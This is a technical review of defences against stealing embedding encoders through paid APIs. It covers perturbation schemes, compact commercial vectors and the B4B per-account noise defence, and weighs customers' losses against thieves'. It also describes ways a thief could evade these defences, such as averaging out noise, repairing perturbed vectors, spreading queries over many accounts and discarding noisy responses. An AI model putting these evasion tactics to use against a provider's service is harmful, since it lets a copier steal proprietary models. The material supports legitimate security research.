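Clustering and duplicate detection depend on the actual distances between embeddings. A news archive might treat two articles as duplicates when their cosine similarity is above 0.95, which works only if the API doesn't shift those values.

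Some customers also need the same input to give the same vector every time, so that they can reuse stored vectors, replace a lost file without rebuilding the whole index, or check that a software update changed nothing.

Perturbation hurts classifiers less than search because the customer trains them on the perturbed vectors. Ponel, Polignano and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, give this as one reason why compressing text embeddings hurts search more than classification. A classifier can partly adjust to a consistent distortion, but search compares vectors with a fixed formula. A classifier also only has to put each item on the right side of a boundary, while search has to rank many candidates correctly, and the gaps between candidates shrink as the collection grows.

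Even some classification methods have no trained part that could adjust to perturbed embeddings. With GraphCLIP, the graph encoder that Xu and colleagues copied, an item gets the label whose vector is closest to its own.

### A search with three results

Suppose a query has the vector (0.80, 0.46, 0.39) and the customer has stored three documents:

- A: (0.80, 0.39, 0.46)
- B: (0.76, 0.36, 0.54)
- C: (0.90, 0.40, 0.17)

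The table shows each document's cosine similarity to the query. In the poisoning row, only document A changes, by a perturbation of length 0.1. The other changes apply to all four vectors.

| What the API returns | A | B | C | Search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean vectors | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.969 | A, B, C |
| Top-k truncation, k = 2 | 0.752 | 0.707 | 0.995 | C, A, B |
| Rounding to one decimal | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.971 | A and B tied, then C |
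| Poisoning, A moved by (0, −0.07, 0.07) | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.969 | B, A, C |
| First two features of every vector | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.995 | A, B, C |

In the example, top-k truncation moves the worst result to the top. The query's two largest features are its first and second, but those of A and B are their first and third, so after truncation each shares only one feature position with the query. Keeping the first two features of every vector deletes the same number of features but preserves the order. Truncation also breaks near-duplicate detection, since the cosine between A and the query falls from 0.995 to 0.752, although identical inputs still get identical vectors. The example exaggerates the problem because a real vector has hundreds of features, and those near the cutoff are usually small. The harm should grow as k falls.

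Rounding turns A and B into the same vector, (0.8, 0.4, 0.5). A search program can no longer rank one above the other, and a duplicate detector would count them as copies. This would be rare at two decimals, because rounding to that precision barely changes the direction of a typical text embedding. Rounding gives the same output for the same input, and can hide tiny numerical differences between servers.

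Poisoning can put B ahead of A by shifting their embeddings slightly. The API computes each shift from the stand-in encoder's errors and ignores what customers search for, so some shifts will leave the results unchanged and others will reverse the order of close ones. If each shift has an L2 norm of at most ε, the distance between two vectors can't change by more than 2ε. Vectors of length one are never more than 2 apart, so for them this limit is only useful when ε is well below 1. The procedure that Liu and colleagues describe uses a randomly altered version of each input, so the same photograph could come back with different poison each time unless the provider fixes the alteration. The poison would also change whenever the provider retrained its stand-in.

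Random noise meets none of the three needs if the API redraws it for every query. For example, two documents might have similarities of 0.51 and 0.50 to a clean query. If the API adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each feature of the documents' vectors and the program ranks by dot product, each similarity typically moves by 0.01 and the order reverses about 24% of the time. The problem is worse in large collections because the largest chance gain in similarity grows with the number of documents. It is about 0.032 among a thousand equally irrelevant documents and about 0.049 among a million.

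The same noise breaks duplicate detection that relies on a fixed threshold. With 1,536 features and vectors of length one, two requests for the same sentence would return vectors with a cosine of about 0.87, so a program that requires at least 0.95 would miss even exact copies. A customer could lower the threshold, because the noise reduces the cosines of all duplicate pairs by about the same amount.

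Dziedzic and colleagues tested a constant shift that adds 10 to every feature. The shift leaves the straight-line distances between vectors unchanged but pushes almost every cosine close to 1, which harms customers in a way that classification accuracy does not show. Customers who use cosine thresholds would have to notice the shift and subtract it, which a thief could also do.

### The compact embeddings that companies sell

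Commercial APIs already return vectors with fewer features or fewer digits on request. OpenAI has a setting that removes features from the end of the vector. Google's *Embeddings* guide and Voyage AI's *Flexible Dimensions and Quantization* describe similar settings. Cohere and Voyage AI also offer low-precision formats, in which each feature takes 8 bits or 1 bit instead of the usual 32. OpenAI's API reference, *Embeddings*, lists only ordinary decimal numbers and base64, which is another way of writing the same numbers.

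| Provider and model | Features per vector | Low-precision formats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-large | Up to 3,072, as the customer chooses | None listed |
| Google, gemini-embedding-2 | 768, 1,536 or 3,072 recommended | None in its advice on size |
| Cohere, embed-v5.0-pro | Six lengths from 256 to 2,048 | 8-bit and 1-bit |
| Voyage AI, voyage-4-large | 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 | 8-bit and 1-bit |

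The companies present these options as ways to save storage and computing costs. They resemble top-k truncation and rounding, but they do much less damage for the amount of data they remove.

Shortened vectors keep the same features for every input, so any two can be compared position by position, as in the last row of the search example. Most encoders that produce them are trained with Matryoshka representation learning, which pushes the most useful information into the first features. For an encoder with 1,024 features, training reduces the loss for the full vector together with the losses for the first 512 features, the first 256 and so on.

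Matryoshka training may matter less than the fixed positions. Kisako and colleagues cite Takeshita and colleagues, who found that encoders without this training can tolerate moderate shortening just as well, and that the training helps mainly when the shortening is severe.

Unlike decimal rounding, low-precision formats fit the scale of the features. The 8-bit format that Ponel and colleagues tested divides the range between each feature's smallest and largest values in the data into 256 equal steps. For a feature between −0.1 and 0.1, one step is about 0.0008, slightly finer than rounding to three decimals. Rounding to one decimal would leave that feature only three possible values.

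Voyage AI's guide illustrates the 1-bit format with eight sample features between −0.085 and 0.040. The format records a 1 for each positive feature and a 0 for the rest, giving 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. Rounding the same features to one decimal place would turn six of them into zero and the other two into −0.1, and so lose the sign of every positive feature.

### How much search quality compact vectors lose

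Ponel and colleagues compared shortened and low-precision vectors on 38 text tasks. The table gives their results for mxbai-embed-large, an openly released encoder with Matryoshka training, as a percentage of its score with full vectors.

| Vector | Classification | Clustering | Sentence similarity | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 of 1,024 features | 97 | 97 | 100 | 92 |
| 64 features | 87 | 85 | 96 | 67 |
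| 8 features | 53 | 57 | 79 | 6 |
| All features, 8 bits each | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

With 8 features, classification kept about half its score, while search almost stopped working. The search figures probably overstate performance, because Ponel and colleagues used three small collections and left out the large ones to save time.

The 8-bit format reversed the pattern, reducing classification performance by 4% without affecting search. The vectors evidently still held the information, so the loss may have come from training the classifier on whole numbers up to 127 instead of small fractions.

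Ponel and colleagues also tested the 1-bit format, which reduced the search score to 49%. That figure is misleadingly low because the test software packed eight features into each byte and then treated the byte as a single number, so the first feature counted 128 times as much as the last. They call their 1-bit results a lower bound. Kisako and colleagues, who kept the bits separate, found only a small loss with a different encoder.

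Kisako and colleagues also combined the two kinds of compression on gte-Qwen2, the encoder with 3,584 features. Keeping the first 32 features at two bits each preserved 97.8% of its classification score but only 48.0% of its search score, so a provider who measured only classification would have missed the loss in search quality.

Truncating embeddings to the lengths that companies recommend lowers scores far less. Google reports that its older gemini-embedding-001 scores 68.16 on a standard set of text tasks with 2,048 features, 67.99 with 768 and 63.31 with 128. According to OpenAI, text-embedding-3-large cut to 256 features still beats the company's older text-embedding-ada-002 with 1,536. These scores are averages over several kinds of task, so the losses in search may be larger.

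Tests of search alone give a similar picture down to a few hundred features:

- *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) reports results for an encoder that finds program code from a written description. It kept 99.9% of its search score with 256 of 768 features, 97.5% with 128 and 83.9% with 32.
- *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) compares five larger encoders on patent search. They kept 94–98% of their scores with 512 features and at least 88% with 256.
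- MongoDB, the database company that owns Voyage AI, reports that low-precision vectors from voyage-3-large kept more than 95% of the results that full-precision vectors found.

Search scores also may not reflect changes that matter to other customers. *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* (2026) examines vectors shortened with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. On a collection of scientific claims, cutting vectors to 128 features lowered the search score by only 3.4 points out of 100, but 22% of the nearest neighbours changed. At 32 features, the score fell by 19.2 points and 51% of the neighbours changed. The search score counts only whether documents marked as relevant appear near the top. A customer who uses the neighbours directly, for instance to recommend similar products, would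 notice the change even at 128 features.

### Encoders trained to give sparse vectors

Top-k truncation sets most features to zero in the output of an encoder that wasn't trained to work without them. *Beyond Matryoshka* instead applies truncation while training its conversion to longer vectors, so those vectors are designed to be mostly zeros.

This should avoid much of the trouble in the search example. The conversion is trained to preserve similarity, so it should learn to keep the same positions for similar documents, because keeping different ones would make their vectors less similar. Customers can then compare the vectors sensibly even though the set of nonzero entries depends on the input.

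The greater length also adds information. The choice of which 32 positions are nonzero can carry up to 169 bits in a vector with 512 positions and up to 298 bits in one with 8,192, before counting the values in those positions. A sparse vector can therefore contain more information than an ordinary vector truncated to the same number of nonzero entries, even when it looks heavily truncated. The theft experiments with top-k used ordinary encoders, so they don't show how well a thief could copy a sparse encoder.

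### What compact vectors offer a thief

Most of an embedding's useful information fits into a small part of it. Kisako and colleagues found that gte-Qwen2 kept 96.0% of its search score with 512 features of two bits each, less than 1% of the original data. A thief wants much the same information as a customer. If a vector of 256 features supports search almost as well as the full one, a copied encoder that reproduced those 256 features perfectly would also search almost as well.

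However, compact vectors might still make the encoder harder to steal. A customer only uses the vectors, while a thief has to train a network to predict them for new inputs. Each short vector gives that network fewer numbers to learn from, and the missing features might have helped it learn the others. The thief might then need more queries or end up with a worse copy. The copy could also search an index of full-length vectors only by their first 256 features.

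No published experiment seems to have stolen an encoder using the shortened or low-precision vectors that companies sell. The nearest evidence is from Liu and colleagues, who found that keeping 200 of 512 features or rounding to two decimals barely affected stolen copies of small image encoders. Elaasar and Lopes reconstructed sentences from commercial embeddings but did not test shortened vectors, so whether shortening would hinder that reconstruction is also an open question.

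A thief can avoid the compact formats by requesting full vectors. OpenAI charges by the length of the input text, so full vectors cost no more than shortened ones. Cohere can return the 8-bit and full-precision versions of a vector in a single call. Compact formats would limit a thief only if the provider stopped selling full vectors, and that would limit every other customer too.

### Whether any provider perturbs its vectors

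*BESA* doesn't name any provider when it claims that many have adopted perturbation defences, and it supports the claim only with a laboratory result.

OpenAI's guide offers some evidence that the company does not use the simplest defences. It prints part of a sample vector, with features such as −0.024047505110502243 and −0.00004547132266452536. Top-k truncation would almost certainly have set the second feature to zero, and so would rounding to four decimals. But the sample may be old, and nobody can detect random noise or poisoning from a single vector.

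Attacks on live services give a little more evidence about whether providers perturb their embeddings. Tamber and colleagues made good copies of encoders from OpenAI and Cohere in 2024, so any perturbation those companies used at the time didn't prevent theft. In 2026, Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4% of short health-related requests word for word, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, from the vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Heavy random noise would probably have made that impossible. Neither result rules out a mild perturbation or one that affects only certain accounts.

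A provider might also keep a defence secret, so it may be in use even if the documentation doesn't mention it. Outsiders could repeat a query to check for noise that changes each time, but a perturbation that stays the same is harder to find. The detector in *BESA* recognised defences with more than 99% accuracy in the paper's experiments. Running it on commercial APIs would test more directly whether providers use these defences.

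## Why customers often lose as much as thieves

In most published tests, a defence that hurt the thief also hurt the customer, sometimes more. The same conflict appears throughout research on model theft. Zhao and colleagues call the trade-off between usefulness and security critical. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which covers theft of language models, argues that stronger perturbation harms honest users and is therefore hard to deploy where quality matters.

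### The argument and what it implies

The argument has three premises:

1. The API returns the same vectors to customers and thieves.
2. Whatever a downstream classifier can use in the perturbed vectors, it can also use in the vectors of an accurate copy.
3. A perturbed encoder is not much harder to copy than a clean one.

If all three are true, SA can't fall far below TA. The thief only needs to copy the perturbed encoder, not reconstruct the clean one, because the perturbed vectors are good enough for the provider to sell.

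The size of the possible drop depends on agreement, in this case between a classifier built on the copy and the customer's classifier. The thief can be wrong where the customer is right only on images where the two disagree. This gives a lower limit:

SA ≥ TA − (1 − agreement)

For example, if TA is 74% and agreement is 95%, SA is at least 69%. It will usually be higher, because the thief is right and the customer wrong on some of the other 5% of images.

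The definition of selectivity can also be rearranged to show what a defence has to achieve:

selectivity = (TA − SA after the defence) − (TA − SA before it)

A defence is selective only if it harms the copy more than the service. With the Food101 encoder and an L∞ limit of 0.1, poisoning lowered SA by 36 points, but the gap between TA and SA grew only from 1.6 points to 7.4. The selectivity was therefore 5.9.

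This argument explains what usually happens, but it doesn't prove that a selective defence is impossible. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) introduced an "adversary-benignity curve" for judging an attack and a defence together by how useful the model remains to honest users and to the thief. It left theoretical bounds on that curve to future work. Whether SA can fall far below TA thus depends on how well the argument's premises hold in practice.

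### Do customers and thieves get the same vectors?

Truncation, rounding, poisoning and noise all apply one rule to every query, so a thief who sends the same photograph as a customer gets what the customer would get. A provider can instead perturb embeddings more for some accounts than for others, as Dubiński and colleagues do.

In the main experiments, the customer sent traffic signs and the thief sent a mixture of ImageNet photographs. A provider could exploit such a difference if it knew of pictures that only thieves send. But an encoder is supposed to handle any input, and Dziedzic and colleagues point out that any query might be valid because the provider can't anticipate customers' tasks. A thief could also switch to more ordinary-looking pictures with little effect on SA, which changed by less than 1 point on CIFAR10 with the choice of surrogate images.

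### How accurate are the copies?

An accurate copy has to agree with the API on the customer's pictures as well as the thief's. The evidence that copies of large encoders do this is mixed. Sha and colleagues copied three large, undefended public image encoders (ViT, CLIP and MAE). The thief queried them with STL10 photographs, and the downstream task was CIFAR10. The last column applies the inequality above to their results.

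| Target encoder | TA (%) | Agreement (%) | Lowest possible SA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 89.6 | 94.2 | 83.8 |
| CLIP | 90.3 | 90.5 | 80.8 |
| MAE | 90.0 | 62.4 | 52.4 |

Agreement alone guarantees the thief an SA within 10 points of TA for ViT and CLIP, but it guarantees very little for MAE. Agreement also depends on the pictures the thief uses, and it fell to 59.8% when the thief queried CLIP with small grey pictures of clothing.

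Dziedzic and colleagues also found wide gaps when they used 250,000 queries to copy an encoder trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, again with no defence.

| Downstream task | TA (%) | SA (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 10 types | 91.9 | 90.2 | 1.7 |
| House numbers, 10 digits | 79.4 | 71.5 | 7.9 |
| STL10, 10 classes | 94.9 | 85.8 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR10, 10 classes | 90.3 | 80.0 | 10.3 |
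| CIFAR100, 100 classes | 71.5 | 57.0 | 14.5 |

The gap was widest on the 100-class task, where a classifier needs the most detail from each vector. With 50,000 queries, SA on that task was only 35.1%.

These gaps existed without a defence, so a provider can't credit them to one. But they make the argument weaker when the encoder is large, because the copy already misses some of what the service offers, and a perturbation might make it miss more. Nearly all the tests of perturbation used small encoders, which are easy to copy well, so they provide little evidence of whether this happens with large ones.

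### Does perturbation make copying harder?

A thief's network trained on perturbed vectors may learn to reproduce the perturbation, in which case its vectors are about as useful as the ones customers buy. It may instead average the perturbation out, which makes its vectors more useful than the customers'. The provider gains only if the perturbation disrupts training so badly that the thief's network misses information customers can still use.

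Truncation and rounding have no obvious way of causing that kind of disruption. Each applies a fixed rule to the clean vector, and a network that can learn the clean vectors can learn something close to the altered ones. Poisoning is designed to make copying harder. Liu and colleagues tested 30 settings of truncation and rounding and 30 of poisoning, and their results reflect this difference. Selectivity was above 5 points in 12 of the poisoning settings but in only one of the truncation and rounding settings, the odd Food101 result at k = 5.

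So the third premise can fail. But customers lost less than 5 points in only 4 of those 12 settings, all of them L2 limits on the CIFAR10 encoder.

A service that is harder to copy may also just be slightly more expensive to copy. Two results without a defence show how cheaply a thief can gain accuracy:

- Liu and colleagues let the thief train for 200 passes over the data instead of 100. SA rose from 79.43% to 81.74%, which was higher than the target encoder's own 80.67%. The extra training would take about seven minutes on one graphics card.
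- Wu and colleagues ran the same attack with 25,000 images instead of 2,500. SA on CIFAR10 rose from 71.98% to 76.23%. At Clarifai's price, the additional queries would cost $72.

Neither team repeated these runs against poisoned vectors. More data and training should help the thief if the poison varies enough between images to average out, but not if it pushes similar images in the same direction.

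### Comparing the defences at a small cost to customers

Any of these defences can ruin a copy if the provider applies it harshly enough, so comparing their largest effects on SA is misleading. *Model Privacy* (2025) proposes comparing defences only within a given level of utility loss, which it defines as

utility loss = average over an honest user's queries of ℓ(clean response, returned response)

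where ℓ is a loss function that represents the user's interest. The proposal follows the way statisticians compare tests, by asking which detects the most real effects at the same rate of false alarms.

For embeddings, the accuracy that customers lose on their own task is a better choice of ℓ than the distance between the two vectors, at least for customers who train classifiers. Adding 10 to every feature makes that distance very large but barely affects a downstream classifier.

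The table applies this idea to the traffic-sign results of Liu and colleagues, showing the change in percentage points from the undefended values for one mild setting of each defence.

| Defence | CIFAR10: TA / SA | STL10: TA / SA | Food101: TA / SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation, k = 100 | −2.6 / −0.8 | −2.1 / +0.3 | −3.3 / +0.2 |
| Rounding, m = 2 | −0.2 / −0.4 | −0.4 / +1.1 | −0.4 / 0.0 |
| Poisoning, L2 limit of 3 | +1.8 / −8.3 | −1.4 / −0.9 | −5.6 / −5.3 |

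Only feature poisoning on CIFAR10 hurt the thief much more than the customer. On Food101, even a limit of 3 was not mild. At a limit of 1, customers lost 1.6 points and the thief lost 3.1.

Dziedzic and colleagues saw small rises in TA, similar to the one on CIFAR10, when they added random noise. They suggest that the noise acts as a regulariser that stops the classifier from fitting accidental details of its training vectors. A rise this small could also be due to chance.

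### How far these results generalise

All the figures in that table come from one downstream task, one attack and one design of target encoder, a ResNet18 with 512 features. Even small changes in the customer's training can affect accuracy more than the defence does. When Liu and colleagues trained the downstream classifier for 100 passes instead of 500, with no defence, TA on CIFAR10 fell from 80.67% to 65.47%. SA fell slightly more, from 79.43% to 62.45%. TA varied by more than 16 points across all the classifier settings they tried, but the gap between TA and SA stayed between 1.2 and 3.0 points. Selectivity depends only on that gap, so it is more reliable than either accuracy alone.

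The choice of attack is a bigger problem. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) tested a language-model defence against a thief with plain API access and a thief who could also write the opening of the model's response. How effective the defence seemed depended on which access the thief had. In the encoder experiments, the thief did not try to correct the perturbed vectors, which is the easiest case for a provider to defend against.

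The defences' failures in these tests are better evidence than their successes. One working attack is enough to show that a defence doesn't stop theft, because a thief can choose that attack. The good poisoning result on CIFAR10 shows only that one attack did badly, and a thief could try Cont-Steal, RDA or longer training.

The findings on customers' losses generalise less well. Traffic signs were the hardest of the four tasks, and a provider whose customers all had easy tasks might truncate heavily without complaints. Sha and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested other tasks with stronger attacks, and also found that truncation and noise badly damage the service. But nobody appears to have measured both TA and SA under these defences for a large commercial encoder, or for any text encoder.

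### Why a copy can beat the service it came from

The argument explains why SA stays near TA, but not why SA often exceeds TA, as it did in 16 of the 21 truncation settings and with all three encoders after rounding to one decimal.

Customers often lose as much as thieves, probably because the perturbation affects customers both in training and at every prediction. It affects a thief only while training the copy, which then runs on the thief's own computer, where nothing truncates or rounds its output.

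A copy trained on damaged vectors can return better vectors than it was trained on, because networks tend to smooth out sudden jumps. Suppose one feature is 0.02 for stop signs and 0.04 for yield signs. After rounding to one decimal, the customer gets 0 for both. The rounded value jumps from 0 to 0.1 when the clean value passes 0.05, but a network trained on a few thousand images will probably learn a gradual slope. It might return 0.01 for stop signs and 0.03 for yield signs, which a downstream classifier can tell apart.

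Truncation creates similar jumps. With k = 50, a feature might rank 45th in one photograph and 55th in another that looks almost the same. The API returns the feature's value for the first and zero for the second, while a copy is likely to return something in between for both.

This explanation fits the tables, but nobody has tested it directly, and a copy might do better for other reasons. Wu and colleagues suggest that a target encoder fits its own training data more closely than the copy does, so the target performs worse on unfamiliar pictures. With no defence, their copy of an STL10 encoder reached 70.67% on house numbers, compared with 61.85% for the original.

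The thief's network design may matter as well. Liu and colleagues used a ResNet34 for the copy by default, and when they tried it on undefended targets with weaker designs, the copy beat the original every time. For example, with a VGG19 target trained on CIFAR10, the target's accuracy (TA) was 26.88% and the copy's (SA) was 41.69%. When the copy had a less expressive design than the target, it did worse than the original. Truncation might turn a good target into a poor one, which a ResNet34 copy would then improve on in the same way.

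Their results allow a rough check of this alternative. The table compares DenseNet121, a weaker target with no defense, to a ResNet18 whose truncated embeddings gave customers similar accuracy.

| Training data | DenseNet121, no defence: TA / SA (%) | ResNet18, truncated: TA / SA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 57.21 / 60.75 | 60.99 / 69.77 (k = 30) |
| Food101 | 60.46 / 61.78 | 62.91 / 75.84 (k = 30) |
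| CIFAR10 | 59.78 / 61.69 | 56.59 / 61.39 (k = 10) |

Copies of the weaker encoder beat it by 1 to 4 points, while copies of the truncated encoder beat it by 5 to 13. The network design therefore doesn't seem to account for the whole difference, though the two encoders differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

An easy, direct test would be to truncate the stolen encoder's vectors to the same k and train a new downstream classifier on them. If SA fell to about the level of TA, the thief's advantage must have come from using untruncated vectors. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

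### Information destroyed and information hidden

A perturbation destroys information when it turns different clean vectors into the same returned vector. If 0.02 and 0.04 both become 0, no calculation on that 0 can recover which value it was. Customers and thieves both lose this information, and customers get less accurate results if their task depends on it.

A perturbation hides information when the clean vector can still be recovered from the returned one. One example is the constant shift that Dziedzic and colleagues tested, which reached a selectivity of 10.3.

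So hiding is the more promising way to hurt thieves without hurting customers, but a thief may be able to undo it, as with the constant shift.

The best poisoning result probably involved hidden information too. With an L2 limit of 3 on CIFAR10, customers classified 82.43% of the traffic signs correctly, while the thief's copy reached only 71.12%. The vectors the API returned must have contained enough information about the signs for the customers' accuracy, so missing information can't explain the gap. The thief had vectors for different pictures, so this doesn't prove that a better attack would have closed the gap.

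Information that is missing from one vector may also be recoverable from many. Random noise, for example, averages out over repeated queries. Rounding errors can partly average out too, if the queries are slightly altered versions of the same image. Suppose a feature is 0.04 for a photograph and varies evenly between 0.01 and 0.07 across its altered versions. One third of the versions are above 0.05 and round to 0.1, and the rest round to 0. Their average is 0.033, which is much closer to the true value than either 0 or 0.1. RDA and Cont-Steal already query altered versions of each image, so they could benefit from this without any change.

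Finally, features contain overlapping information. If two features usually rise and fall together, a thief who sees only one can estimate the other, and an approximate value is usually enough to build a copy.

### What BESA recovered

*BESA* is the main published attempt to repair perturbed vectors before training a copy on them. It adds this step to existing attacks. The table shows the accuracy of the stolen encoder without and with the repair, for the attack by Liu and colleagues on CIFAR10. In the last column, the thief had prepared for the other two defences but not for the one the provider used.

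| Defence | Thief prepared for it: SA without / with repair (%) | Thief not prepared for it: SA without / with repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k truncation | 63.55 / 76.12 | 61.82 / 69.13 |
| Rounding | 64.57 / 77.23 | 59.33 / 71.62 |
| Random noise | 62.33 / 78.59 | 60.66 / 71.24 |

The repair raised SA by 13 to 16 points when the thief had prepared for the defence, and by 7 to 12 points otherwise. If these gains are reliable, much of the harm to thieves came from information that the defences had hidden or that a thief could guess. The gains also suggest that tests against thieves who don't adapt make perturbation look stronger than it is.

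The paper's largest gain, 24.63 points, came from an easier case. The task was recognising handwritten digits, the provider combined rounding with noise, and the thief used the simplest of the three attacks.

Several gaps make the results hard to interpret. The paper gives no SA without a defence, so it isn't clear how much of the damage the repair undid. It states the variance of the noise but not the value of k or the number of decimals. The rounding result is the hardest to explain, because the thief lost less than 1 point from rounding to two or three decimals in the earlier CIFAR10 experiment, which leaves almost nothing to repair, yet here the repair gained nearly 13 points. The provider may have rounded much more coarsely. The repaired attacks may also have had an advantage, since the paper describes starting the copy from an already trained ResNet-50 and doesn't make clear whether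 the plain attacks did the same.

Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Without the repair, the simplest attack scored 79.65% against truncation on handwritten digits in one set of results and 57.43% in the other. These scores should match, because the defences the repair was prepared for shouldn't affect an attack that doesn't use it. In the tests against noise where the repair was unprepared, three of the scores for one dataset are identical to those for another, which looks like a copying error. Repair helped with every attack and dataset, so that general finding doesn't depend on these entries, but the exact gains are less certain.

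The paper doesn't report customers' accuracy for any defence, which is its most important omission. Its introduction reports that SA falls from 78.12% to 42.07% under poisoning but omits the customers' loss of about 30 points at the same setting. A provider can't tell from the results whether the repair defeated defences that customers would have tolerated or ones that had already ruined the service.

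A customer receives the same vectors as the thief and could run the same repair on them before training a classifier and before each prediction. If TA then rose as much as SA, selectivity would be unchanged, and paying customers would be doing extra work to undo the defence.

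## Perturbing only the accounts that look like thieves

A provider could return clean vectors to most accounts and perturb only the vectors it sends to accounts whose queries suggest theft. The difficulty is telling customers and thieves apart.

### Near-duplicate queries

Dziedzic and colleagues looked for accounts that send several altered versions of the same picture, as a thief using Cont-Steal or RDA does. Their API compares each new query with the account's earlier ones using the projection head, a small network that contrastive training attaches to the encoder and that developers usually discard afterward. The head's outputs for two versions of one picture should be especially similar. If a query is too close to an earlier one, the API returns random noise with a mean of 1,000 instead of the embedding.

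Noise with a standard deviation of 20 lowered the thief's accuracy from 53.1% to 41.2% and the customer's from 66.9% to 65.4%, a selectivity of 10.4. Larger standard deviations did not lower the thief's accuracy further.

However, this thief was using a poor attack. A simpler one in the same paper, which sends each picture once, reached 66.3% with the same 9,000 queries when there was no defence. The detector would have found nothing in that attack or in the one by Liu and colleagues, which also sends each picture once.

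The detector made many mistakes too:

| Cosine similarity that counts as a near-duplicate | Queries wrongly flagged (%) | Near-duplicates missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.45 | 31.4 | 9.4 |
| Above 0.50 | 15.5 | 21.3 |
| Above 0.55 | 7.0 | 34.1 |

If the API returned noise for 15.5% of the photographs a customer wanted to classify, and the classifier could only guess among ten classes for those, accuracy would fall by about 9 points. The reported loss was 1.5 points, so the accuracy test may have used a stricter threshold, or clean vectors at prediction time. Some honest customers also send near-duplicates, such as successive frames of a video.

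### How B4B turns coverage into noise

The B4B defence of Dubiński and colleagues measures how varied an account's queries are. A customer with one task sends similar inputs, whose embeddings lie in a small part of the embedding space, while a thief who wants to copy the encoder's general abilities needs embeddings from all over that space.

The API handles each query in five steps:

1. Run the encoder to get the clean vector.
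2. Find the vector's bucket. The buckets divide the space into 4,096 regions, so that similar vectors usually fall into the same one. A simple way to build them is to pick 12 random directions and record which side of each the vector lies on, which gives 2¹² combinations.
3. Mark that bucket as used by the account, and compute the account's coverage c, the share of all buckets it has used so far.
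4. Convert c into a noise level σ and add random noise with that standard deviation.
5. Apply the account's private transformation and return the result.

The record for each account needs only 4,096 yes-or-no entries, or 512 bytes. ImageNet pictures filled every bucket after about 50,000 queries when there were 256 buckets, but never filled more than 40% of them when there were 16,384.

The cost function in the fourth step is

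σ = λ · (exp(ln(α/λ) · c/β) − 1)

The provider chooses a coverage β that it considers too high and the noise level α to apply at that coverage. A small λ keeps the noise close to zero until coverage approaches β. Dubiński and colleagues set α to 1, β to 0.8 and λ to 10⁻⁶. With these values the formula becomes σ = 10⁻⁶ · (10^(7.5c) − 1), so each additional 10 percentage points of coverage multiplies the noise by about 5.6.

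| Coverage | Noise level σ |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 1 |

In the tests, the customers' tasks covered less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, while the thief's ImageNet pictures covered 80% after about 100,000.

### What a private transformation does

A thief could easily avoid the noise by opening many accounts and keeping the coverage of each one low, so B4B also gives every account its own random transformation. This transformation might shuffle the features, insert constant features, or turn the vector into a string of bits. It might also be affine, which means it multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector.

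Rotation is one kind of affine transformation. Suppose the encoder has two features and gives (3, 1) for a stop sign and (1, 2) for a yield sign. If the API rotates every embedding it returns to account A by a quarter turn, the account gets (−1, 3) and (−2, 1) instead.

The rotated features are as useful as the clean ones to the customer who owns account A. A classifier that subtracts the second clean feature from the first gets 2 for the stop sign and −1 for the yield sign, and one that adds the two rotated features gets the same numbers. More generally, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* that rotation preserves all lengths, angles and distances.

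The rotation doesn't hurt a thief who uses only account A either. The copy learns to output rotated vectors, which requires at most a different final layer, and a downstream classifier adapts to them just as the customer's did.

The thief then opens account B, whose vectors the API rotates by a half turn. For the stop sign, the API returns (−3, −1). If the thief trains one copy on both accounts' answers using squared distance, the copy learns to output their average, (−2, 1), which is what account A receives for a yield sign. The rotation spoils the pooled data, although each account's data is still usable alone.

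In practice, classifiers lose a little accuracy when they have to adapt to transformed vectors. Zhang and colleagues studied thieves who rotate, rescale and shift a copy's vectors to erase a watermark. These changes lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points on a face-matching task and by 0.9 to 2.8 points on four text tasks.

Dubiński and colleagues tested how their transformations affect customers when no noise is added. On CIFAR10, affine transformations and shuffling changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Converting embeddings to strings of bits lowered accuracy more, by about 7 points on images of house numbers with one encoder and 11 with another.

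The experiments covered only classifiers, and the transformations can cause problems for customers who use the embeddings for search. Unlike a rotation, a general affine transformation can stretch the space and change which documents are nearest to a query. A company with two accounts also couldn't search one index from both, because each account gets a different transformation.

### What B4B did to customers and thieves

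The main test used the same SimSiam encoder as the uniform-noise comparison, and each account had its own affine transformation. The last column gives the selectivity for the thief with 50,000 queries.

| Downstream task | TA (%), no defence / B4B | SA (%), 50,000 queries, no defence / B4B | SA (%), 100,000 queries, no defence / B4B | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 90.41 / 90.24 | 65.2 / 35.72 | 68.1 / 12.01 | 29.3 |
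| STL10 | 95.08 / 95.05 | 64.9 / 31.54 | 63.1 / 13.94 | 33.3 |
| House numbers | 75.47 / 74.96 | 63.1 / 19.74 | 61.5 / 19.96 | 42.9 |
| Clothing | 91.22 / 91.7 | 88.5 / 70.01 | 89.0 / 69.63 | 19.0 |

These are by far the best results of any defence for encoders. No customer lost more than about half a point, while the thief lost 18 to 43 points with 50,000 queries. Feature poisoning's highest selectivity was 15.4, and customers lost 24 points at that setting. B4B also worked when the thief queried with images from LAION, a collection from the open web, and when the target was a DINO encoder.

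Later vectors carry more noise, so a thief who trains on all of them does worse with more queries. A thief with 100,000 vectors could discard the last 50,000, which should bring the CIFAR10 score back up from 12% to about 36%. Keeping only the earliest and cleanest vectors might raise it further. The published test doesn't include a thief who discards vectors.

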